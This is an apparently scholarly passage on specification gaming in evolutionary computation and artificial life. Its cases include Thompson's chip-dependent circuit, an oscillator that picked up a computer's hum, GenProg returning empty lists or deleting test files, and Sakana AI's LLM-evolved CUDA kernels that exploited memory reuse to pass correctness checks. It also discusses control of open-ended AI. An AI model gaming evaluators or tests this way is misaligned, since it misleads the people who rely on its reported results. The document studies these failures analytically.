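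To find out which cells mattered, he wrote a program that fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis indicated that they adjusted the timing of signals passing next to them, but did not explain the core of the timing mechanism.

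Thompson admired the circuit, calling it "highly efficient", and thought a human designer would probably have needed much more silicon. A designer has to divide a circuit into parts and restrict how they interact in order to work out what it will do, whereas evolution only requires measuring the result. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) later proposed the general hypothesis that conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits, and that evolution may find better designs among them.

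Thompson also tested the circuit outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, which was within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to flicker. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone flickered instead. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on its own physical behaviour, which changes with temperature.

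Performance also depended on the circuit's position on the chip. When Thompson moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Thompson called this over-fitting to the conditions of evolution "the outstanding problem" with giving evolution a free hand. In the same paper, he presents the use of unplanned physical effects as both the main discovery and the main obstacle to applying it. It can be both because success depends on what the circuit is for. It did exactly what he had asked for on the chip where he asked for it, which makes it an unexpected valid solution, but a manufacturer who wanted to sell thousands of them would have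 called it a failure.

Thompson's proposed remedy resembles adding noise to a simulator. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to score it on how well it worked across all of them. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score worse on the others. He warned that this might not work, because no test could include every combination of conditions. Similarly, however long Taylor and Massey tested a simulated swimmer, they could not be sure that it would keep swimming afterwards.

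Robustness became its own line of research. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson proposed making fault tolerance part of the task evolution has to solve, so that engineers would not have to add spare parts afterwards. He returned to reliable electronics in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* in 1998, and again in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, written with his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell, in 2000. A NASA technical brief, *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics*, instead proposes evolving a new circuit when the temperature changes, or a set of circuits that together cover a wide range. This approach uses evolution to correct temperature drift, which had affected the circuit evolved in Thompson's experiment.

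### Oscillators that did not oscillate as intended

Unlike Thompson's circuit, some evolved oscillators did not quite do their job even under test conditions. An oscillator is a circuit that switches its output up and down at a regular frequency, with no input to copy.

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs paper, reports circuits that measured close to the target frequency in the fitness test by aliasing a harmonic. They ran at a multiple of the target frequency, but the test registered the target. Aliasing happens when equipment samples a signal too slowly. If the target is 100 cycles a second and the equipment checks the output 1,000 times a second, a circuit running at 900 cycles a second completes nine-tenths of a cycle between checks. Each reading therefore falls a tenth of a cycle short of the previous one's position, as it would for a 100-cycle signal running backwards,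 and a test that counts cycles gives the same result for both.

The evolved frequencies also changed with temperature and from chip to chip. The paper's abstract describes these sensitivities as having "negative implications", much as Thompson had.

Jon Bird and Layzell published another experiment in 2002. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), they wanted a circuit that produced a particular frequency through internal feedback. The circuit that evolved acted as a radio instead of generating the oscillation itself. It picked up the hum radiated by a nearby computer and passed it to the oscilloscope that measured the output. AI safety writers later used the case as a warning.

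The circuit was a success by the fitness function, since the right kind of signal reached the oscilloscope, but it was useless as an oscillator because the signal would vanish when somebody switched off the computer. Layzell told Salon that he had felt "a mixture of respect and humor", and compared it to a child solving a common problem in an original way. This is one of the clearest expressions of pleasure in an exploit from anyone near the field. Layzell also cared whether circuits worked, since he had worked with Thompson on making evolved circuits robust.

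### Feldt's landing aircraft

In software, the first sign of an exploit was often a score that looked too good. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. As Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, describe it, the aircraft hooks a cable, and the system slows the aircraft by pressing on two drums attached to the cable. The software was meant to stop the aircraft quickly and smoothly without damaging it or hurting the pilot.

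Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then checked the physics simulator, which miscalculated the force when the hook caught the cable.

A computer that stores a number in a fixed amount of memory can count only up to a limit before it starts again at zero. With 16 bits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, and adding one gives 0. The evolved controllers applied so much force that the calculation sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot and gave the controller a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same settings would have torn the aircraft apart or killed the pilot.

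Because evolution was so good at finding inputs that broke a simulator, Feldt repurposed it to test software by deliberately trying to break it. It could also help engineers refine their requirements, because a strange solution often points to a condition they forgot to state. Lehman and colleagues report that others later recognised this work as an early contribution to "search-based software engineering".

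### Fitness function debugging

A team that included Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate layout by a standard geological criterion based on how the waves line up. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters. But the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert who looked at them said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them as a solution.

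The people in this story were delighted before anyone had recognised the exploit. They were pleased, as any engineer would be, because they thought the method had worked, not because they had a taste for surprise.

Geologists had found the criterion reliable enough to make it standard, presumably because they used it to choose among layouts that already looked like real ground. No geologist would have proposed piles of rocks, so the criterion did not need to rule them out, but the evolutionary search was not limited to realistic layouts. Lehman and colleagues conclude more generally that fitness functions often omit things experts know but have never had to state.

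Mansanne, Schoenauer and their co-workers published the case in 1999 under the title *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers*. It suggests a simple procedure in which a team runs the search, shows the highest-scoring results to somebody who knows the subject, and asks what makes some of them silly. Each answer is a condition that was missing from the formula, which the team can add before running the search again. The exploit is then a kind of test result, useful because it helps the team add the expert's unstated knowledge to the formula.

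The procedure requires patience and an expert who can recognise a bad result. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to discover a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and evolution found a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed this. The physicists corrected the model, but the next run violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

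Punch's team thought the result showed where the model was incomplete. The same result irritated the physicists, understandably, because they had wanted a new form of carbon and had received two lists of defects in their own work.

### GenProg and the empty list

The programs that GenProg produced make the missing conditions especially easy to see. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. Its developers included Stephanie Forrest, co-author of the 1993 survey of genetic algorithms in artificial life. A user supplies a set of tests, and modified programs that pass more of them are likely to have more offspring.

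When researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. The researchers had not also required the output to contain the same items as the input. A human programmer would hardly need to be told this, and Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind.

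In other experiments, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with no correct output to compare against, the test gave every program in the population a perfect score.

Unlike in the empty list case, the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over its rivals, since they all received perfect scores too. Selection could not have favoured it for the deletion, which may well have been an accident of mutation that disabled the scoring, though it would still have ruined the experiment.

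A third project limited programs' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. In each case the researchers changed the scoring or banned the behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs. Lehman and colleagues do not say how often such failures occurred or how much work the repairs took.

### What the researchers needed

The dates don't show that engineers drew the general lesson from exploits before artificial life researchers did. Engineers should have been first if a fondness for emergence had kept artificial life researchers from learning from exploits. Brooks warned the field about simulators in 1991. Sims's warning about bugs, which included a remark about debugging, came three years before Feldt's aircraft landed suspiciously well. Feldt and Mansanne's team developed the idea much further than Sims did, which makes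 sense because finding errors in a simulator or a formula was more useful to them.

Both attitudes existed among researchers at Sussex, where Jakobi, Husbands, Harvey, Thompson and Layzell all worked in or around artificial life. Jakobi's team treated reliance on one simulator's details as a defect because they needed controllers that would transfer to a real robot. Thompson first wanted to know what evolution could do with real silicon, so he deliberately left it free to rely on one chip's details. When he turned to circuits that other people might use, he also saw such reliance as a problem.

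The comparison is limited because nobody gave the same exploit to researchers with the same goal but different tastes. Purpose and taste also tend to go together, because people who enjoy surprises may choose projects in which a surprise does little harm. And taste can affect a project before anyone interprets its results. Taylor and Massey, who complained about how easily evolution satisfied their formulas, often looked at a run after a few generations and continued only if "interesting or unusual" creatures seemed to be evolving. They admitted that both standards were subjective. They could therefore have stopped a run early because its creatures looked dull, even if those creatures swam as intended.

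## Open-ended evolution: experiments that drop the objective or bring it back

Engineers dealt with exploits by repairing the simulator, the test or the scoring formula. Some artificial life researchers hoped to do without the formula through open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of organism or behaviour without a fixed goal. A creature can't meet a goal in an unintended way if there is no goal. More recently, several groups have evolved programs using language models and an automatic score, and exploits of the score have reappeared.

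### How to tell whether evolution is open-ended

Lehman and Stanley noted in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that the field had never agreed on a precise definition of open-ended evolution. One writer they quote wanted evolution to keep creating individuals more complex and diverse than the ones it began with, while another asked only that it keep producing novel forms.

In 1991 Norman Packard and Mark Bedau, who later defined weak emergence, proposed a way to measure it. Their "activity statistics" give each component of an evolving system, such as a gene, a counter that goes up by one at every time step in which the component is present. The activity of component *i* at time *t* is therefore

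*a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = the number of time steps up to *t* in which *i* was present.

Harmful genes soon disappear and leave low counts, while useful genes persist. A useless gene can also persist for a while by luck, so later versions of the method add a "shadow" population for comparison, in which parents are chosen at random. If hardly any gene in the shadow population lasts more than 80 steps, a gene with a count of 500 in the real run has probably survived because it is useful. If new genes keep passing 80 throughout the run, the system is still producing adaptations.

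The statistic doesn't require a fitness function or a judgment about which creatures are interesting, so it can't identify an exploit. The program in Tierra that requested memory for 72 instructions and used only 36 would get the same count as any other program that survived as long.

Systems without a goal turned out to be less inventive than people had hoped. Lehman and Stanley, citing several studies, conclude that Tierra and similar systems all struggle to keep producing novelty. Larry Yaeger observed in 1987 that nobody could suggest a truly open-ended alternative to the fitness function. He later built one candidate, PolyWorld, in which simulated agents live in a two-dimensional world with no goal except survival. The agents evolved flocking and foraging, which the program did not specify, but innovation eventually seemed to slow there too.

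Alastair Channon's system Geb addressed some criticisms of PolyWorld and passed a test of open-endedness based on Bedau and Packard's work, but Lehman and Stanley did not think its results came near the diversity or complexity of nature. Geb's pass wasn't an exploit, because nobody had bred it to pass the test. But a system can evidently satisfy a formula for open-endedness without being open-ended in the sense people mean, just as a creature can score well on "distance travelled" without walking.

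*Open-Ended Evolution*, by Taylor, Bedau, Ofria, Packard, Stanley and others, describes a workshop in York in July 2015 where researchers discussed these problems. According to the abstract, the workshop's two main conclusions were that there is more than one interesting kind of open-ended evolution, and that researchers should separate the behaviour they can observe from the mechanisms they think produce it. For example, researchers can observe a steady supply of new organisms, but Ray's idea that creatures must copy themselves to achieve it is a claim about mechanism and could be wrong.

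### Rewarding behaviour for being new

When goal-free worlds ran out of novelty, many researchers concluded that the worlds needed more lifelike detail. Joel Lehman, who later led the 2018 collection of anecdotes, and Kenneth Stanley tried a simpler approach called novelty search, an algorithm that scores each individual by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour already found in the search. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) first presented the idea at an artificial life conference, and their 2011 paper develops it in full.

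The researcher first chooses how to describe a behaviour as a list of numbers and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of an individual *x* is its mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, *μ<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the *k* nearest. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of individuals that were highly novel when they appeared. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already been. The novelty score replaces the fitness function, and evolution otherwise proceeds as usual.

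The main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze, controlled by an evolving neural network. The robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley described its behaviour by where it stopped, and measured the difference between two behaviours as the squared distance between their stopping points. Suppose *k* is 3 and a robot stops in a crowded corner, 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours. Its novelty is the mean of the squared distances, (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours, scores about 122, even if the corridor leads away from the goal.

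For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary algorithm with an ordinary fitness function,

*f* = *b* − *d*

where *d* is the robot's final distance from the goal and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive. They also tried selecting parents at random. The mazes contained dead ends that brought the robot close to the goal without letting it through. In the hard maze, a robot had to pass through areas with much lower fitness before it could get there. Any robot that finished within five units of the goal had solved the maze.

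| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness function | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | no runs given |

Search with the fitness function succeeded three times in the hard maze, or four according to a later passage in the same paper, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Either way, it did about as well as choosing parents at random. Novelty search almost always succeeded there, after an average of about 35,000 evaluations. In the medium maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations.

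Lehman and Stanley then tried a walking task, with a two-legged simulated robot and a limit of 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced controllers that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the fitness function. The best controller travelled 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the fitness function.

Novelty search gets a good deal of help from the way each robot's behaviour is described. The task was to reach a place, and the novelty score rewarded reaching new places, so in a closed maze the search will probably reach the goal eventually. Lehman and Stanley knew that the choice of description biases the search, and they varied it. Recording the robot's position 200 times along the way, not just at the end, did little harm. Describing each robot only by its fitness score did much more, reducing the successes in the hard maze to 11 of 40.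 Two robots at the same distance from the goal then had the same description, even if one had stopped in a dead end and the other was on the way round it.

### A deceptive objective and a misspecified one

Lehman and Stanley argue that objectives often mislead search. They put this as a riddle: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." A fitness function rewards individuals that resemble the final solution, but the steps that lead there may not resemble it at all. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens round your fingers when you pull. To get out, you must first push your fingers further in, and a fitness function that rewarded moving them apart would penalise that step. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know which steps to reward.

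This criticism of fitness functions comes from inside artificial life, but it differs from the warning that exploits suggest. The maze's fitness function gives its highest score to a robot standing on the goal, which is what the researchers wanted. Lehman and Stanley call it "deceptive" because a search that follows it gets stuck. A search that follows a misspecified function, by contrast, may work very well and take the population straight to a behaviour nobody wanted.

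Falling over can illustrate either fault. Sims's formula was misspecified because he let height evolve, so a tall enough tower could outscore any walker by falling over. Lehman and Stanley's two-legged robot had a fixed body, and the trial ended if it fell, so it could gain only a short distance by falling. Their fitness function therefore correctly ranked good walkers highest, but early controllers that lunged forwards and fell could outscore clumsy ones that had begun to move their legs in a useful rhythm.

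Novelty search helps with the second case. Once the archive contains several ways of falling, another fall scores low, and eventually the robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Novelty search would not have solved Sims's problem, because somebody still has to pick out the successes. Lehman and Stanley checked every robot against the goal to know when to stop. If Sims had searched for novelty and then picked the fastest creature by his original formula, he might still have chosen a tower, though the search would have kept other creatures for him to look at.

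The two researchers said it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is "better", and they suggested using it to find rough solutions and then refining those with a fitness function. Another researcher's experiments in the same maze supported this advice, since novelty alone reached a solution fastest but combining novelty with fitness produced more exact ones.

### Exploits in a search for novelty

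Without an objective, there is none for a behaviour to defeat, but the physics simulator still contains the same errors, and a search for novelty can reward creatures for exploiting them. The collision code might sometimes throw a creature into the air, as it did in Sims's jumping runs, and the creatures might land at random over a wide area. If novelty is measured as squared distance, a creature that lands 20 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 400, while a new way of walking that ends 2 metres from the nearest old one scores 4. The search would fill up with thrown creatures, and since no two land in the same spot, storing them in the archive would not stop later ones from scoring highly.

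Something similar happened in the maze with two walls missing, where the robot could leave and wander in the empty space outside. Out there, almost any small change to its controller took it somewhere new. Novelty search succeeded in 5 runs out of 100, not significantly better than the 2 with the fitness function. The simulator worked correctly, and the robots did what the score rewarded. But Lehman and Stanley wanted behaviour that had something to do with mazes, and here the novelty score did not single it out.

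Novelty is therefore a formula too, and it can be misspecified for a researcher who wants useful or interesting novelty. Lehman and Stanley note that after solving the ordinary maze, the search could go on indefinitely producing robots that stop in slightly different places, which a human observer would find "underwhelming". They left the gap between complex and interesting behaviour for future research. They also suggested a compromise that counts an individual's novelty only if it meets some minimum requirement. That would keep robots inside the maze, but somebody has to write the requirement, and it may also have loopholes.

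### Language models and the return of the score

Language models gave researchers new ways to produce variation and to judge the results. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces open-endedness from artificial life to such systems. Lehman and co-workers used a language model trained on code to make the mutations. Random mutation usually breaks ordinary code, but a language model can often rewrite it without breaking it. Other projects tried to capture what people find interesting, which Lehman and Stanley's distance formula left out.

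The Darwin Gödel Machine applies evolution to programs that write programs. Its name refers to an older theoretical design for a machine that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody could build a practical version, and *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with testing. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, repeatedly selects one to modify its own code, and keeps the result if it meets certain conditions. It uses an archive for the reason Lehman and Stanley gave, that a mediocre agent today may be a step towards a better one. But the system also has an objective, since tests measure how well the agents write code.

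AlphaEvolve, which combines language models, evolution and an automatic evaluator, depends even more plainly on a score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied it to mathematics in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It suits problems where the goal is to find a complicated object with a good numerical property, such as a function that satisfies an inequality with a better constant than any known. Setting up a problem typically took at most a few hours.

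Such an evaluator could go wrong if, for example, it tested whether a function is never negative by checking only 1,001 evenly spaced points. A function that dips below zero between two of the points would pass, and might well score higher than any function that obeys the rule. Mathematics has an advantage over robotics here, because people can state exactly what "never negative" means but have no equally exact definition of walking. They can also check a single promising function rigorously afterwards.

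### Sakana AI's fast programs

The best-documented exploits in this group come from Sakana AI, a company that used language models and evolution to speed up programs for graphics processors. Most of a neural network's running time goes to operations such as multiplying large grids of numbers, and each operation runs as a small program called a kernel. Programmers usually call ready-made kernels through a library such as PyTorch. Writing a faster one in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its processors, takes rare skill.

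Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, announced a system that did this automatically. They used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, and released an archive of about 30,000 kernels that they described as verified. The median speedup over PyTorch was 1.34 times, but they reported speedups of 381 and 147 times for two operations. An evaluator credited a kernel's speed if its output matched PyTorch's.

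Outsiders soon found that some of the kernels were bogus. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI acknowledged in February that evolution with language models is powerful but can also "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

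*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, shows how a fault in memory can have this effect. It lists kernels that do nothing. If the computer reuses memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation, the evaluator reads that answer and credits it to the new kernel, which gets an excellent score because doing nothing is very fast. Other programs on the list call PyTorch's own routines instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never use it. Random mutation would be unlikely to produce code like that, but a language model has been trained on a lot of code that calls PyTorch.

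Sakana AI's researchers returned to the problem in September. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, well ahead of a rival system. They then found that most of the gain came from loopholes. When they removed the contaminated tasks, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times.

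A few false speedups are enough to do this, and some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. If 197 tasks had a speedup of 1.49 times and three had a false speedup of 110 times, the mean of all 200 would be about 3.1, but the median would hardly change.

Many of the loopholes were in the tasks. In some, the correct output was always so close to zero that a kernel could pass by returning only zeros, as it could if the right answers never exceeded 0.001 and the test tolerated errors of 0.01. Other kernels relied on particular inputs, or left out operations that were redundant in that task. Leaving out redundant operations is less clearly an exploit, since it is normally good programming, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure how fast a kernel can do the work.

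They responded with a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings. They also used language models to screen proposals. In each round, the system generated eight proposals and ran the four that the models rated most likely to be correct. The models looked for errors in compilation, memory use and arithmetic, and judged 73% to 82% of cases correctly on balanced sets of only 30 kernels. Screening saves time, but none of the three checks is specifically for cheating, so they may miss a kernel that copies the right answer without any arithmetic error.

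The stricter benchmark also showed that kernels for two simple operations had adapted to the exact input sizes used during evolution and lost some of their speed at other sizes. This was a milder problem, similar to the way Thompson's circuit depended on one area of one chip. A kernel for a more complex operation kept its speed at other sizes.

### What the developers and their readers called it

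Lange and colleagues put "cheating" in quotation marks, wrote mostly about loopholes, pitfalls and bad task design, and treated the problem as a fault in measurement. Their statement on the wider effects of the work discusses the environment and access to computing power, but not exploits. The Stanford lab used the AI safety term "reward hacking", but its response was also practical. It published the patterns, advised readers on how to tell whether a claimed speedup made sense, and improved the tests.

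Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, covered the episode in issue 401 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "Fun stuff – reward hacking" (Clark, 2025). Clark has thought about the dangers of AI far more than most people, so his amusement can't have come from ignorance of the warning. People can find an exploit funny and still understand what it implies, which weakens any argument that treats the laughter of artificial life researchers in the 1990s as evidence that they missed the warning.

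By 2026 other developers treated such kernels as routine contamination. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a new system with Sakana AI's archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If they classified it as "Gaming", or found that it only called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved to the next fastest. Starting with the fastest makes sense because skipping the work usually makes a kernel faster.

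Sakana AI's mistake was to publish speedups that it had not checked well enough, much as the team that searched for underground rock layouts had at first believed its high scores. Once the exploit was known, nobody in this sequence seems to have mistaken it for a discovery.

### Creativity and control

Researchers who want open-ended evolution have less to check their results against than the kernel researchers, who knew what they wanted and so could recognise a fake and tighten the test. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can control an open-ended system without losing the creativity that makes it worth running. Clune and Lehman had also led the 2018 collection of anecdotes, and Lehman had argued against objectives for more than a decade. His career is evidence against the idea that people who like unplanned results can't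 see the danger in them, although he wrote about safety only after AI safety had become a field.

Ecoffet and colleagues separate what the experimenter wants (the "ideal objective") from what the algorithm rewards (the "explicit incentives"). In ordinary machine learning, the incentives follow fairly directly from the objective, as when accuracy is rewarded to get an accurate classifier. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence in an open-ended world might reward only survival and reproduction, in the belief that intelligence will eventually help. The reward is a guess about what drives creativity, and the experimenter has much less control over the result. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter's role to regulating an economy rather than designing a product.

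Agents that can learn also have incentives of their own. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people want food and sex, and pursuing these may not help them reproduce when food is plentiful or contraception is available. AI safety researchers usually worry about such a gap, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it has also been valuable, since people devoted entirely to reproduction would have had little room for art, justice or intellectual work. An experimenter might therefore want agents that outgrow the incentives under which they evolved.

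The analogy does not support quite that much. Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolution as if somebody had started it to produce beneficial intelligence, and people then judge the result by human values, which evolution itself produced. The builders of an open-ended system would not be its products, so they might be horrified by what its agents had become even if the agents approved. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that much depends on whether evolved agents would share human values or respect human beings, and they leave the question open.

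Their evidence on control is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But releasing cane toads in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Breeding may be more predictable because breeders choose the parents in every generation, a choice people give up when they release an animal into an ecosystem.

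Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments to run while the stakes are low. One would copy an open-ended system partway through a run, continue the copies with different random numbers, and measure how far they diverge. Another would use novelty search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that collides with a wall. A third would evolve agents in one simulator and test them in a more accurate one, as a convenient stand-in for moving from simulation to the real world. They expect many of the near-term risks to come from behaviour that fails in that move.

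*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes a firmer position. It sees a trade-off between creativity and control, and argues that guidance that works early in a run may stop working later, so people would have to keep updating it. It also calls alignment a distinct problem for open-ended systems, because the usual methods assume a fixed, written objective. This last point fits Tierra better than AlphaEvolve or the kernel work, where people did write down an objective and the problems came from what they left out.

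Other researchers want to give the systems more freedom. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its own code but not the process that maintains the archive and selects parents. *Darwin Godel Machine* leaves changes to that process for future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes fixed improvement machinery as a limit on what a system can explore, and favors newer designs that let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The fixed parts also give people some control, but a test that programs cannot edit may still be a poor one, as when Ofria's programs in Avida got past his.

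## What observers and the researchers themselves said about surprise

Researchers' papers usually record what they did about an exploit but not how they felt. Two other kinds of sources describe those feelings more fully. In the 1990s a journalist, two anthropologists and a literary scholar wrote about the people in artificial life, most after long conversations or months of watching. In 2018 a large group of researchers published their own stories of surprise. The outsiders wrote closer to the events but were often interested in something else, while the researchers knew exactly what had happened, though some were looking back over more than twenty years.

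### What the outsiders could see

The journalist Steven Levy (1992) followed the field for several years before publishing *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation*. He talked to most of the field's leaders, including Langton, Holland, Packard, Ray and the physicist Doyne Farmer. His chapter on Tierra tells the story largely in Ray's own words and ends with a quotation from him.

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich spent several months in the early 1990s at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, where he interviewed Langton, Ray, Holland and others. He wrote up the fieldwork in a dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), and a book, *Silicon Second Nature* (1998). His subjects, mostly biologists, computer scientists and physicists, held that life is a property of how matter is organised, and that it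 therefore makes sense to model it in a computer.

Another anthropologist, Lars Risan (1997), studied the Sussex group for *Artificial Life: A Technoscience Leaving Modernity?* He spent eight months of 1994 at the school where Husbands, Harvey and Thompson worked. The group had a core of three researchers, with four or five others and ten to twenty doctoral students more or less involved. Risan went to their seminars and conferences and followed their e-mail lists. The researchers did not invite him when the research council that handled their funding visited. He sensed that they didn't want an anthropologist to turn an important meeting into a public event. It would have been useful to know whether they described their surprises to the council as they did to one another.

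For *Narratives of Artificial Life*, Katherine Hayles visited Ray in Santa Fe, attended his lectures and read his unpublished working papers. Her essay on Sims, *The Power of Simulation*, relies on his videotape and two papers, so it is her interpretation of his work, not a report of his opinions.

These accounts are less independent than they look. Levy, Helmreich and Hayles all interviewed Ray. Hayles also used Helmreich's interviews, and Risan thanked Helmreich for comments on his drafts. Readers who learn about the field from these books are relying heavily on Ray, an ecologist who was describing his greatest success.

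### Ray's delight and its retellings

Before that success, Ray's colleagues in Delaware had turned him down for tenure. He told Levy that when he later brought up digital evolution at an ecology seminar there, he was "virtually laughed out of the room." Langton and Farmer liked the idea but warned him not to expect much from it.

In Levy's account, Ray first ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990. He watched a bar chart of how many programs there were of each length, and was "thrilled" when programs of 79 instructions overtook the 80-instruction ancestor. Then a bar appeared for programs of only 45 instructions, which were the first parasites.

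"In my wildest dreams that was what I wanted," Ray told Levy. He made the same point to Gordy Slack in the 1994 magazine profile *Virtual Evolution*, saying that Tierra had fulfilled "my dreams, not my expectations". Ray was delighted because he had got what he wanted years earlier than anyone had thought likely. These remarks should not be used as evidence that he enjoyed exploits, in which a program defeated his purpose.

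The story also changed as people retold it. In Hayles's version, Ray left the program running overnight, expecting at best a change of one or two instructions. The next morning he found an ecology, including a program only 22 instructions long. Levy has him watching the parasites arrive on the screen, and doesn't mention the 22-instruction program in his account of that night. Perhaps Ray watched the screen one night and left the program running on another, and he or his listeners later combined the two. There is no reason to doubt that he was surprised, but the details had become uncertain within a decade.

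Levy made some of the programs sound cleverer than they were. He wrote that hyper-parasites constantly checked for parasites and, on detecting one, used a "Pac-Man-style maneuver" to take its processor time. In the code that Ray explained, the hyper-parasite kept any processor that entered its copy routine, without checking for parasites.

Levy's chapter discusses the program that requested memory for 72 instructions but used only 36, which is the best candidate in Tierra for an exploit that Ray enjoyed. Ray praised its copying loop as a clever technique that human programmers had also invented, though he added that no human would have written it in such a mixed-up style "unless very intoxicated". Levy presents the program as a feat of optimisation and leaves out the doubled request for memory, so readers of the book encountered an accounting trick as brilliant programming. This fits the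 hypothesis that people in and around the field enjoyed exploits as discoveries. But Ray had explained the trick in his own paper, so the omission may be Levy's.

Public enthusiasm is a poor guide to private attitudes, because Ray had a lot to gain from it. After Tierra, he received tenure, a $15,000 prize from IBM and an invitation to spend six months in Santa Fe. Enthusiasm also carried risks. According to Levy, officials at the Air Force's research office responded to Ray's work with some ridicule, and Farmer had to assure the field's funders that it was serious science. A researcher in this position might exaggerate his wonder to a journalist and play it down in a grant application.

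### Playfulness at Sussex

Risan saw a different kind of pleasure at Sussex, an "open playfulness with ideas and positions" that let researchers defend a view without having to defend their identity too. He considered this and the mixture of disciplines among the main reasons artificial life did so well there.

He also noticed that they marked their metaphors carefully. They spoke of a robot's "brain" in quotation marks, sometimes drawing the marks in the air with their fingers. This suggests that they could use lifelike language for fun while remembering that they were talking about a network of simulated neurons.

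The researchers' pleasure in arguing about the nature of life does not seem to have made them lenient about robots. At about the time of Risan's visit, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey were evolving controllers for the Khepera robot, and they gave low marks to those that behaved differently on the real robot than in simulation.

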